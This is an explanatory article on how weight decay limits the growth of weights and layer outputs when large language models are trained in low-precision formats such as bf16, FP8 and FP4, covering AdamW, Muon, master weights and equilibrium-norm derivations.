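# Weight decay and numerical precision in large-model training

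## Training updates, number formats and weight decay

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks in which the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Researchers long used it to reduce overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. In large language models, it also limits how much the weights, and the values the network computes from them, grow over hundreds of thousands of steps. Their size matters because processors do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit number formats. These formats round coarsely, and some have a maximum value that a network can easily exceed.

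### Weights, layer outputs and training steps

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Most of the model's parameters are in weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that training adjusts. A layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W to produce its output, y = Wx. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so doubling every weight doubles the output.

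Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, add each block's output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total, called the residual stream, starts as the token's initial vector. In each layer, an attention block, which moves information between tokens, adds its result, and then a feed-forward block, which handles each token separately, adds another. A model with 60 layers makes 120 such additions, and the addition itself does not limit the size of the total.

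Blocks would behave erratically if the size of their inputs drifted, so most current designs put a normalization layer at the entrance of each block. The most common kind, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square (RMS), which measures the typical size of one entry:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The normalization then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The whole operation is x ← x + F(norm(x)), where x is the stream and F is the block. The block therefore receives an input of ordinary size even when the stream has grown a hundredfold. But normalization does not shrink the stream itself, which the processor must still store and add to in some number format.

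In each training step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the training program combines the errors into a single number, the loss. Backpropagation then computes the gradient G, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The optimizer turns the gradient into an update U and subtracts ηU from the weights, where the learning rate η scales the update. Training on 10 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million tokens takes a million steps.

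RMS also describes the typical size of a matrix's entries, but it does not determine how strongly the matrix can amplify a vector. A matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, by factors called singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For a matrix with A rows, B columns and RMS r, the spectral norm is between r√max(A,B) and r√(AB). A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with an RMS of 0.02 has a spectral norm of 1.28 if all its singular values are equal, and about 82 if only one is nonzero.

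### How the formats divide their bits

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Its value is ±1.fraction × 2^exponent, except for the very smallest numbers. The exponent bits determine how large and how small a number can be. The fraction bits determine how many values the format can represent between one power of two and the next.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Spacing just above 1 |
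|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 (fp32) | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 (1/128) |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 (1/1,024) |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

bf16 is float32 with the last 16 fraction bits removed. It keeps float32's range, so overflow, a value larger than the largest number the format can hold, is rare. The price is resolution: bf16 has only 128 values between 1 and 2, and also only 128 between 256 and 512, where neighbouring values lie 2 apart and the number 257 does not exist. The absolute spacing doubles with every power of two, while the rounding error relative to the value stays below about 0.4% throughout the normal range. fp16 makes the opposite trade. It is eight times finer than bf16 but ends at 65,504.

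*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposes the two 8-bit formats and recommends E4M3 for weights and layer outputs and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range. Neither format covers the full range of values a network produces, so before converting a tensor (any array of numbers, such as a weight matrix) to FP8, software multiplies it by a scaling factor that brings its largest entry close to the format's maximum. It divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication. Any value that still overflows is set to the maximum. The paper simulated FP8 training by restricting values to those FP8 can hold while doing the arithmetic in a wider format. Three quarters of the way through training, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 6.68 in simulated FP8, against 6.65 in bf16.

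FP4 can express only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so one scaling factor for a whole tensor is far too coarse. NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, gives every block of 16 numbers its own factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained with this format on 10 trillion tokens scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for an FP8 counterpart. Only the inputs to most of the large matrix multiplications were in FP4. NVIDIA kept about 16% of the linear layers in bf16, because training diverged when all of them were in FP4, and kept the optimizer's own copy of the weights in fp32.

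### Mixed precision and master weights

Low-precision training normally keeps a separate, higher-precision copy of the weights, which is directly relevant to weight decay. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for fp16. The optimizer applies every update to master weights stored in fp32. Before each step, the software rounds them to fp16, and the model uses the rounded copy to compute its predictions and the gradient. Matrix multiplications take 16-bit inputs but add up their products in fp32.

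Without master weights, fp16 training loses small updates. An update smaller than 2⁻²⁴ becomes zero in fp16, and in a Mandarin speech model about 5% of the gradient values were below that limit even before the learning rate reduced them further. An update that fp16 can represent may still be lost if the weight is more than 2,048 times larger, because the sum rounds back to the old value. When Narang and colleagues updated the speech model's fp16 weights directly, they saw an 80% relative loss in accuracy. With master weights, they matched the accuracy of fp32 training.

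fp16 has a further problem with small gradients, which training software handles by loss scaling. It multiplies the loss by a constant, so that all gradients grow by the same factor, and divides the constant out before the update. One object detector diverged without this step and trained normally with a factor of 8. bf16 does not need it, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, since its exponent range is that of fp32.

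bf16 needs master weights more than fp16 does. Near a weight w, bf16 values are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding to the nearest value discards any change smaller than about |w|/256, according to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026). Late in training, most changes are smaller than that. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of robot-control models, collects several reports of the effect. In one, 77–98% of the bf16 weights of small language models never changed during fine-tuning. In another, a robot-control model succeeded at 94% of its test tasks with master weights and at none without them.

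Large training systems therefore still keep an extra, high-precision copy of the weights. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) cites the systems used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as examples. It proposes eliminating the copy by rounding the weights after every step and feeding the rounding error into the optimizer's momentum, its running average of gradients, so that later updates compensate for the error. In FP8 pretraining of models with up to 2.1 billion parameters, this nearly matched runs that kept the copy and cut static memory by up to a quarter. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

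### AdamW and Muon

Both optimizers that matter for what follows fit one formula:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU

The factor (1 − ηλ) is the weight decay, and λ is the decay coefficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, each step then removes 0.003% of every weight. This is far below the smallest relative change bf16 can represent, so a decay step alone could never change a bf16 weight under rounding to nearest. Decay of this strength works because the optimizer applies it to master weights.

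What distinguishes the optimizers is U. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G

V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)G²

U = M̂ / (√V̂ + ε)

All operations are elementwise. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √V̂ cancels the scale of the gradient, so a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 and one with a steady gradient of 10 both receive an update close to 1. Real gradients fluctuate in sign and partly cancel in M, which makes the updates smaller. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RMS of AdamW's updates is 0.2 to 0.4 in practice.

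Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It accumulates gradients in a single buffer, M ← μM + G. For the update, it replaces M with a matrix O that has the same singular vectors but singular values all close to one. Directions in which the gradient is weak therefore get about as large an update as those in which it is strong.

Computing singular values outright would be slow, so Muon approximates O by an iteration that uses only matrix multiplications. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which leaves every singular value at or below one, and then applies the following step five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315:

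X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each step changes each singular value s to a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵, independently of the others. Over five steps, a value of 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and then 0.70. The resulting values are only roughly uniform; *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, gives their range as 0.7 to 1.3.

The squares of O's entries add up to the sum of its squared singular values, which is about min(A,B). Spread over AB entries, that makes an RMS of 1/√max(A,B), or 0.016 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and less for larger ones. Liu and colleagues compensate for the shape and at the same time match AdamW's typical update:

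U = 0.2 · √max(A,B) · O

Every matrix then receives updates with an RMS of about 0.2, and a learning rate and decay coefficient tuned for AdamW carry over. The rescaling also changes the spectral norm of U, from one to about 12.8 for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, before multiplication by η.

Muon applies only to matrices inside the network. Embeddings (the initial token vectors), normalization factors and the output layer are usually trained with AdamW, so a "Muon run" usually uses both optimizers. According to the PyTorch project, Muon was used in production to train Kimi K2 (one trillion parameters) and GLM-5 (744 billion).

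### L2 penalty and decoupled decay

The usual name for the factor (1 − ηλ) is decoupled weight decay, and the name makes sense only against the older method. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The gradient then becomes G + λW, and plain gradient descent, which uses the gradient itself as the update, gives

W ← W − η(G + λW) = (1 − ηλ)W − ηG

In plain SGD, an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent, and for decades people used the two terms interchangeably. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence fails in Adam, AdamW's predecessor. If λW is added to the gradient, Adam divides it by √V̂, which reflects the size of each weight's recent gradients. If two weights are equal in size but one has gradients around 1 and the other around 0.01, the penalty pulls the second towards zero about a hundred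 times harder, only because its gradients are smaller. Loshchilov and Hutter also proved that, for any optimizer that rescales coordinates unequally, no penalty coefficient reproduces true weight decay.

They fixed this by taking the decay out of the gradient and applying it directly to the weights, as Hanson and Pratt had originally described it in 1988. This change turns Adam into AdamW. On image classification, it reduced test error by about 15% in relative terms, and it beat the L2 penalty under each of the three learning-rate schedules they tried. The experiments used small image networks trained for a hundred or more passes over their data, which is very different from language-model training. The algebra holds in any setting, but the size of the improvement may well be different for language models.

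The word "decoupled" can be confusing because it is used for two forms of weight decay. In the 2017 algorithm, each step removes a fraction of each weight equal to λ times a schedule factor, independent of the base learning rate. In the form now common, the fraction is ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate also doubles the decay. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* therefore calls this second form "coupled", although it is still decoupled in the original sense that the decay bypasses the rescaling of the gradient. Values of λ are not comparable between papers that use different forms.

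### From overfitting to training dynamics

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) traces the penalty on squared weights to Tikhonov's 1943 work on unstable mathematical problems, and its systematic study in neural networks to Krogh and Hertz in 1991. The classical reasoning is that a network with small weights computes a smoother function and is less able to fit the noise in its examples. Loshchilov and Hutter still judged their method mainly by test error. They cited a statistical theory by Aitchison in which decay instead keeps values from "growing unboundedly over time", but their experiments did not pursue it.

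Some observations don't fit the classical explanation of weight decay well. If decay only restrained a model from fitting its data, it should raise the training error, but the 2012 paper on the image classifier AlexNet reported that decay lowered it. Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that networks can memorize their training data completely even with decay switched on. D'Angelo and colleagues used different learning rates to train image classifiers to the same training loss and the same overall weight size. The test errors still differed, though they should have matched if small weights were what made a model generalize.

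The classical argument that weight decay prevents overfitting applies even less to language models. A language model is trained on most of its text only once, or nearly once, so it can hardly overfit that text. Essential AI's researchers relied on this when they used the loss on each new training batch as a stand-in for the error on unseen text. Developers kept using weight decay anyway. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 justified it as "a small amount of regularization" (regularization is the general term for measures against overfitting). Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla team observed that AdamW overtook Adam only after about 80% of the training run, but did not explain why.

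D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and works by changing the course of training. "Never" is a strong word for evidence from a handful of architectures, but when a model sees its training data only once, it is hard to explain the benefit of decay by reduced overfitting. They also credit decay with stabilizing bf16 training. By 2025, the shift away from the overfitting explanation had reached standard descriptions of the method. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) lists controlling weight growth before preventing overfitting when it introduces the L2 penalty.

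The original Muon optimizer had no weight decay. When Liu and colleagues scaled it up for Moonlight, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its advantage over AdamW shrank with larger models and more training tokens. They suspected that weights and layer outputs had outgrown the range that bf16 represents accurately, which "might hurt the model's performance". They therefore added AdamW's weight decay, which they say keeps these values within that range during long training runs.

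## Theory: why weights and layer outputs grow when nothing pulls them back

Liu and colleagues suspected that growth in weights and layer outputs caused Muon's advantage to fade. The weights grow because training adds hundreds of thousands of small steps to each weight matrix, and a sum of many steps in different directions tends to get longer. Only a steady push towards zero would prevent this, and little in a modern network provides one without weight decay.

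### The norm after one step

Without decay, the update rule is W ← W − ηU. It helps to treat the matrix as one long vector whose length, the norm ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The step −ηU changes the squared norm as follows:

‖W_new‖² = ‖W‖² + 2a · ‖W‖ · η‖U‖ + η²‖U‖²

Here a is the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the step. It is 1 if the step points straight outward, enlarging every weight in proportion, 0 if the step is perpendicular to the weights, and −1 if it points straight back toward zero. The last term is positive whatever the direction, so a perpendicular step lengthens the weight vector, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than its other sides.

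Dividing by the number of entries turns the norms into RMS values. With r for the RMS of the weights and s for the RMS of the step, the formula becomes

r² ← r² + 2a·s·r + s²

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) adds a decay term to this recursion and uses it to track the weights of models trained with Muon.

### Unrelated steps and outward steps

If the steps are unrelated to the weights, a averages to zero, so each step adds s² to r² on average. After T steps from zero, r = s√T. This is the growth rate of a random walk, and doubling r takes four times as many steps.

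Even a small, steady outward alignment makes the weights grow much faster. The cross term 2a·s·r increases with the weights while s² stays the same, so the cross term dominates once r exceeds s/(2a). Each step then adds about a·s to r, so growth is roughly linear.

Take a learning rate of 0.00042 and an update RMS of 0.2, so that s = 0.000084, and start from zero. The weight RMS is then:

| Alignment | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
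|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0084 | 0.027 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 8.4 | 84 |

An alignment of 0.01 corresponds to a nearly perpendicular angle of 89.4 degrees, but it is about 40 times the typical cosine between two random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. In the example, the cross term dominates within the first 2,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps the weights are almost four times as large as they would be without alignment. Real runs start from small random weights instead of zeros and lower the learning rate as they go, so the table gives only orders of magnitude.

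### Why the loss does not push back

Normalization largely prevents the loss itself from stopping the growth. Without normalization, if oversized weights made predictions worse, the gradient would point towards smaller weights and *a* would turn negative.

When a normalization layer directly follows a weight matrix W, doubling W doubles its output, and the normalization divides the factor of two out again. The loss is therefore the same for W and cW, for any positive c. *AdamP* (Heo, Chun et al., 2020) proves in one line that the gradient must then be perpendicular to the weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is zero, and by the chain rule it equals the dot product of the weights and the gradient. Each step of plain gradient descent is therefore perpendicular to the weights, which means an alignment of zero, so the norm can never shrink. In ResNets, a common family of image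 classifiers, more than 90% of the weights are scale-invariant in this way.

In transformers that normalize the input to each block, scale invariance belongs to a group of matrices together. Multiplying the token embeddings and every matrix that writes into the residual stream by the same c makes the stream c times larger at every depth, and each normalization cancels the factor (provided there is also one before the output layer, as is usual). The gradient for the whole group is therefore perpendicular to the group's weights, though this need not hold for each matrix. In a language model with 932 million parameters, Apte found that the raw gradient was, on average across layers, nearly perpendicular to the weights throughout training.

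Under plain gradient descent, the growth of such weights slows as their norm increases. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) note in *Rotational Equilibrium* that the gradient is inversely proportional to the norm, so doubling the weights halves the gradient. If nothing else changes, the norm grows only as the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling it takes sixteen times as many steps.

### Updates that keep their size

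AdamW and Muon remove this brake because the size of the gradient cancels out of their updates. If every gradient in the network became a thousand times smaller, both optimizers would soon take steps as large as before.

*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies simplified versions of Adam and Muon as members of one family. Each member limits the step to a fixed size and picks the direction within that limit that best matches the gradient. Simplified Adam limits the largest entry of the step, and simplified Muon limits its spectral norm. However, the constant ε in Adam's denominator makes the updates shrink once gradients become small compared with ε. Fan and colleagues saw this change in their experiments, but with the tiny values of ε that people use in practice, training would have to run unrealistically long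 before it happened.

Kosson and colleagues find that when gradients are pure noise, AdamW's updates have a fixed RMS of √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)). With the common β₁ = 0.9 this is 0.23, within the range of 0.2 to 0.4 that Liu and colleagues observed. Muon's rescaled update should have an RMS of 0.2, but Apte measured only 88% of the ideal value because five iterations do not fully equalize the singular values. This shortfall would reduce every figure in the table by about 12%.

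Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Muown* that Muon limits the size of each step but not the size of the weights. The rescaled update of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a spectral norm of about 12.8 before it is multiplied by the learning rate. At the example's learning rate, 100,000 such steps could in principle add up to a spectral norm of 540.

### How momentum turns perpendicular gradients outward

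Even if every gradient is perpendicular to the weights, the updates are not, because both optimizers use momentum. When the optimizer computes a gradient, it moves the weights in the opposite direction, which gives them a small component in that direction. At the next step, momentum applies most of the same gradient again. This repeated part of the update points along the component the weights have just gained, so it increases their norm. The same happens at every later step until the gradient has faded from the running average.

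Heo and colleagues calculated that, in gradient descent, momentum makes the squared norm grow 1 + 2β/(1 − β) times as fast if the updates have the same size with and without it. Here β is the fraction of the running average that carries over to the next step. For β = 0.9 the factor is 19, so the norm grows √19, or about 4.4, times as much, which would raise the example's 0.027 to about 0.12. Kosson and colleagues get nearly the same answer for AdamW by adding up everything that a single gradient contributes to the weights over all later steps. This gives an RMS of η per gradient instead of 0.23η. If the gradients are unrelated to one another, the weights reach η√T, or 0.13 in the example.

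So a weight RMS of 0.027 after 100,000 steps is too low for any optimizer with strong momentum, and 0.10 is a better estimate. Apte's measurements for Muon are consistent with this: the momentum buffer and the final update both pushed the weights outward, although the raw gradient did not. At the end of training, when the learning rate was 0.00048, Apte's fitted lines give an alignment of about 0.027 with ordinary decay and 0.010 with a form of decay that weakens as the learning rate falls. But all of these runs used weight decay, which gradually removes old updates. The weights therefore consist mostly of recent updates, which resemble the current one more. Without decay, the alignment may well be lower late in a run.

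### Why cross-entropy rewards larger outputs

The output layer has no normalization after it, so its scale does affect the loss, and minimizing the loss can make the weights grow. The layer computes one number, a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. With only two candidates, if the correct one's logit is higher by m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). A lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a lead of 4 gives 0.018 and a lead of 8 gives 0.0003. Once the correct token has the highest logit, the model can always lower the loss by enlarging the weights to scale up all the logits by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the candidates unchanged.

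Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a linear classifier can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent increases its weight norm forever, because the loss has no minimum at any finite norm. The norm grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, since the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero. It doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. Updates of a fixed size don't slow down this way. If AdamW or Muon keeps stepping in the same outward direction at a constant learning rate, the norm grows linearly.

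Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, observed such outward steps in small networks trained without weight decay on tasks such as addition modulo 113. Once the networks got every training example right, the updates turned towards the direction that only scales up the logits. In the output layers, the cosine between the update and this direction reached 0.9, compared with 0.01 in the worked example.

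D'Angelo and colleagues also attribute unbounded weight growth to this property of cross-entropy, in image classifiers that see their data many times. The argument is weaker for language models because text is only partly predictable. If a model gives a continuation a probability of 0.1% and that continuation occurs, the loss is 6.9, so scaling up all the logits stops reducing the loss at some point. Training still pushes towards larger logits on tokens that the model can predict with near certainty, such as the second half of a common word.

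### Growth measured in trained models

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, gave an early account of this growth in a language model. They examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model that its developers had trained with the AdaFactor optimizer. In every layer, the parameter norm grew almost exactly as the square root of the number of training steps, and it grew faster in later layers. The alignment between the weights and their updates rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero.

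The recursion gives square-root growth, as observed in T5, for perpendicular steps of constant size. But T5's learning rate fell as one over the square root of the step number, which would have nearly stopped the growth if the updates before scaling had kept a fixed size. The measured steps instead grew slightly. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the gradients grew with the weights and offset the falling learning rate. AdaFactor's usual setting, which makes each step proportional to the size of the weights, would have the same effect. If the steps had pointed steadily outward, Merrill and colleagues' model would predict growth as e^(√t), far faster than they observed.

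They also tested whether weight decay prevents the growth. They trained small transformers with AdamW for one pass over Wikitext-2, a collection of about two million words from Wikipedia, and varied the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Large coefficients stopped the growth, but values around 0.01, then a standard choice, did not. These results are weak evidence about current practice, because the typical coefficient today is ten times larger and the runs were short. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.01, decay takes about 100,000 steps to shrink a weight by two thirds, and one pass over Wikitext-2 is a small fraction of that.

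For Muon, the best evidence comes from Lion and colleagues, who trained a 500-million-parameter model. Without decay, the spectral norms of its matrices drifted upward throughout the run. A matrix's spectral norm can grow because its rows get longer or because they turn towards a common direction, which the matrix then amplifies strongly. Lion and colleagues split the squared spectral norm into one factor for row length and one for alignment. The row-length factor rose in step with the spectral norm, while the alignment factor rose briefly at the start and then stayed bounded. When they fixed the row lengths at their initial values, the steady growth disappeared. This intervention is stronger evidence than the curves alone, and it fits the recursion, which concerns the size of the weights, not their arrangement.

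*Musec* (2026) reports spectral norms of 300 to 400 in a medium-sized GPT model trained with Muon at a learning rate of 0.2. With variants of Muon that clip the spectrum, the norms stayed below 10. The learning rate is very high compared with the example above, but learning rates are not directly comparable across versions of Muon because they scale their updates differently.

### From weights to layer outputs

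A weight RMS of 0.1 or even 1 is no problem for any 16-bit format. Layer outputs are more likely to cause problems, because many depend on several matrices, and the growth of each matrix multiplies that of the others.

The output of a single matrix grows in proportion to its weights. If the input has 4,096 entries with an RMS of 1 and is unrelated to the weights, the output has an RMS of 64r, where r is the RMS of the weights. This is 1.7 for r = 0.027 and about 6 for r = 0.10. Training, however, makes the weights depend on the inputs. The gradient of a matrix is a sum of products of its inputs and the error signals at its output, so the updates consist of patterns that the layer has recently seen. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) treats a trained matrix as the sum of its initial values and all past updates. If successive updates are aligned with the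 inputs in a similar way, the whole matrix becomes aligned with them too, and its outputs are larger than 64r. The output RMS can be at most the spectral norm of the matrix, which for r = 0.10 may be anywhere between about 6 and 400.

An attention block uses one weight matrix to compute a query vector for each token and another to compute a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is the attention logit, which determines how much the first token takes from the second. Because both matrices multiply into the logits, doubling both quadruples the logits.

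Queries and keys may also drive each other's growth. *QUEST* (2026) explains that a longer query makes a token concentrate its attention on fewer others, and a longer key draws more attention to its token. When attending to a token lowers the loss, training lengthens that token's key, which can then lengthen the queries related to it. In the extreme, each token attends almost entirely to one other token, which is a known cause of unstable training.

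The softmax that follows limits the effect of the logits to some extent. It turns them into attention weights that add up to one, so the result is an average of value vectors, however large the logits are. A third matrix produces the value vectors and a fourth converts their average into the block's output, so doubling both matrices quadruples the output.

Feed-forward blocks in current models usually contain a gated unit, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

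F(x) = W_down (g(W_gate x) · (W_up x))

The function g is close to zero for very negative numbers and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Where its input is large and positive, the block's output is proportional to the product of all three matrices, so doubling each matrix makes the output eight times larger. An older feed-forward block without the gate has only two matrices, so doubling both quadruples the output. This follows from rules that Merrill and colleagues set out for how the parts of a network respond when all weights grow by the same factor. Each matrix contributes one power of that factor, multiplying parts adds their powers, and summing parts with equal powers leaves the power unchanged.

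The residual stream then adds the outputs of all the blocks. In the model with 60 layers and 120 additions, if each output has an RMS of 1, their sum has an RMS of about 11 when they point in unrelated directions and 120 when they all point the same way. If the weights make the block outputs grow, this sum grows too. Some individual entries, known as activation outliers, can be much larger than these typical values.

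### Where normalization hides the growth

Because each block normalizes its input, the loss curve looks the same whether the residual stream has an RMS of 10 or 1,000. But an output with an RMS of 1 changes a stream of RMS 10 by a tenth, and a stream of RMS 100 by only a hundredth. As the stream grows, later blocks must therefore produce larger outputs to have the same influence, which requires larger weights. The faster growth in T5's later layers is consistent with this explanation, although Merrill and colleagues did not test it.

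Some models also normalize the queries and keys before taking their dot product, so the size of the query and key matrices no longer affects the attention logits. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) tracked the largest logit in a model with 400 million parameters over 100 billion training tokens. The logit rose ever more slowly and levelled off. The remaining rise came from the learned factors that the normalization applies to each coordinate, which can still grow. The query and key matrices can also keep growing, because the gradient does nothing to shrink them, but this growth doesn't show in the logits. Its only effect on training is to lower the matrices' effective learning rate, because a step of the same size turns a larger matrix by a smaller angle.

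Normalizing a block's input does not limit the size of what the block computes afterwards. In a gated unit, for example, the product forms after one normalization and enters the residual stream before the next. If the unit's three matrices grow, nothing scales the product back to an ordinary size before the processor has to represent it.

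## Theory: how decoupled decay limits the size of weights

Decoupled weight decay pulls weights toward zero, which the loss does not do. It removes a fixed fraction of every weight at each step, so the pull strengthens as the weights grow, while the updates of AdamW and Muon stay about the same size. Above a certain size, decay outweighs the updates, so the weights cannot stay there, whatever the data or the loss. This limit can be derived in a few lines of algebra. In practice, the weights usually settle at a size dozens of times smaller, which has to be calculated separately.

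### The hard limit

Suppose that no update U has a norm larger than c. Decay leaves (1 − ηλ)W, and the optimizer then subtracts ηU. The norm of the result is at most the sum of the two norms:

‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + ηc

This requires ηλ ≤ 1, which is no restriction in practice, because at λ = 0.1 only a learning rate above 10 would violate it. Subtracting c/λ from both sides and collecting terms gives

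‖W_new‖ − c/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖ − c/λ)

If the norm is at or below c/λ before the step, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the norm stays at or below c/λ. If it starts higher, the excess shrinks by at least a fraction ηλ per step. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove the result in this form in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*. It holds for any matrix norm and any update direction.

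Rewriting the update rule shows why the limit has to exist:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W + ηλ(−U/λ)

The weights are a running average of the past values of −U/λ, with a memory of about 1/(ηλ) steps, so their magnitude cannot exceed the largest magnitude among those values.

The value of c depends on the optimizer and on the norm. Plain Muon sets all singular values of its update to about one, so c = 1 for the spectral norm and the limit is 1/λ, or 10 at λ = 0.1. (The usual five iterations can leave singular values as high as 1.3, which raises the limit to 13.) Moonlight's scaling multiplies the update by 0.2√max(A,B), and the limit rises by the same factor:

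‖W‖ ≤ 0.2√max(A,B) / λ

For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix at λ = 0.1, this is about 90. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it is 128.

For AdamW, the natural norm is the size of the largest weight. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, no entry of its update can exceed about 1.17, so no weight can stay above 11.7 at λ = 0.1. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, show that if AdamW uses the full dataset at every step and converges, it in effect minimizes the loss subject to a limit on the size of the largest weight.

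### What the limit costs, and how loose it is

Chen and colleagues prove a matching result for Muon. If the learning rate falls to zero at a suitable pace and the gradient noise vanishes, Muon with decay converges to a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for minimizing the loss subject to a spectral norm of at most 1/λ. In this idealized case, decay does not worsen the result as long as a good solution lies within the limit. But real gradients stay noisy. The weights stop moving on average only when the average update equals −λW, and noise that cancels out over many steps cannot provide that. Some consistent gradient has to remain, so training settles slightly short of the minimum.

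If the best solution lies outside the limit, Muon can't reach it. Apte proves this for a simple loss that measures the squared distance to a target matrix. With λ = 0.1, Muon can get no closer than 2 to a target whose largest singular value is 12, for any momentum and any starting point. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) gives a convergence guarantee for Muon with decay, but Apte points out that its proof wrongly assumes a spectral norm of at most 1, where only a bound of 1/λ holds. Apte also notes that the feed-forward blocks of transformers can have spectral norms above 1/λ. Moonlight's scaling allows larger norms, raising the limit ninefold for a 2,048-wide matrix.

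Weights are usually far below the limit. To reach it, the optimizer would have to apply the same outward update for tens of thousands of steps. Jianlin Su (苏剑林), who co-wrote the Moonlight report, says in his essay *Why Did We Choose to Try Muon?* (2025) that the spectral norms of trained matrices are often far below it. Chen and colleagues did observe the limit taking effect in a ResNet-18 image classifier with λ = 2, where all singular values dropped below 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. They found the same in language models with 100 and 300 million parameters. But they used coefficients of 2 and 4, which are 20 to 40 times the typical 0.1. At ordinary settings, the limit rules out unbounded growth but does not predict how large the weights will be.

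### The equilibrium norm

For a realistic estimate, the direction of the updates has to enter the calculation. Adding decay to the recursion for the weight RMS r gives, apart from negligible terms,

r² ← (1 − 2ηλ)r² + 2a·s·r + s²

where a is again the outward alignment of the step and s its RMS. Writing s = ηu, with u for the RMS of the update before the learning rate scales it, r stops changing when

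2λr² = 2a·u·r + ηu²

Decay, on the left, then cancels the growth on the right. The solution is the equilibrium norm, expressed here as an RMS:

r = u(a + √(a² + 2ηλ)) / 2λ

Without alignment, this simplifies to u√(η/2λ). The table continues the earlier example, with η = 0.00042, u = 0.2 and now λ = 0.1.

| Alignment | Equilibrium RMS with decay | RMS without decay, 100,000 steps | RMS without decay, 1,000,000 steps |
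|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 84 |

The last row is again the hard limit of 2, which is the update RMS of 0.2 divided by λ = 0.1. At an alignment of 0.01, the weights settle at about 1/85 of that limit.

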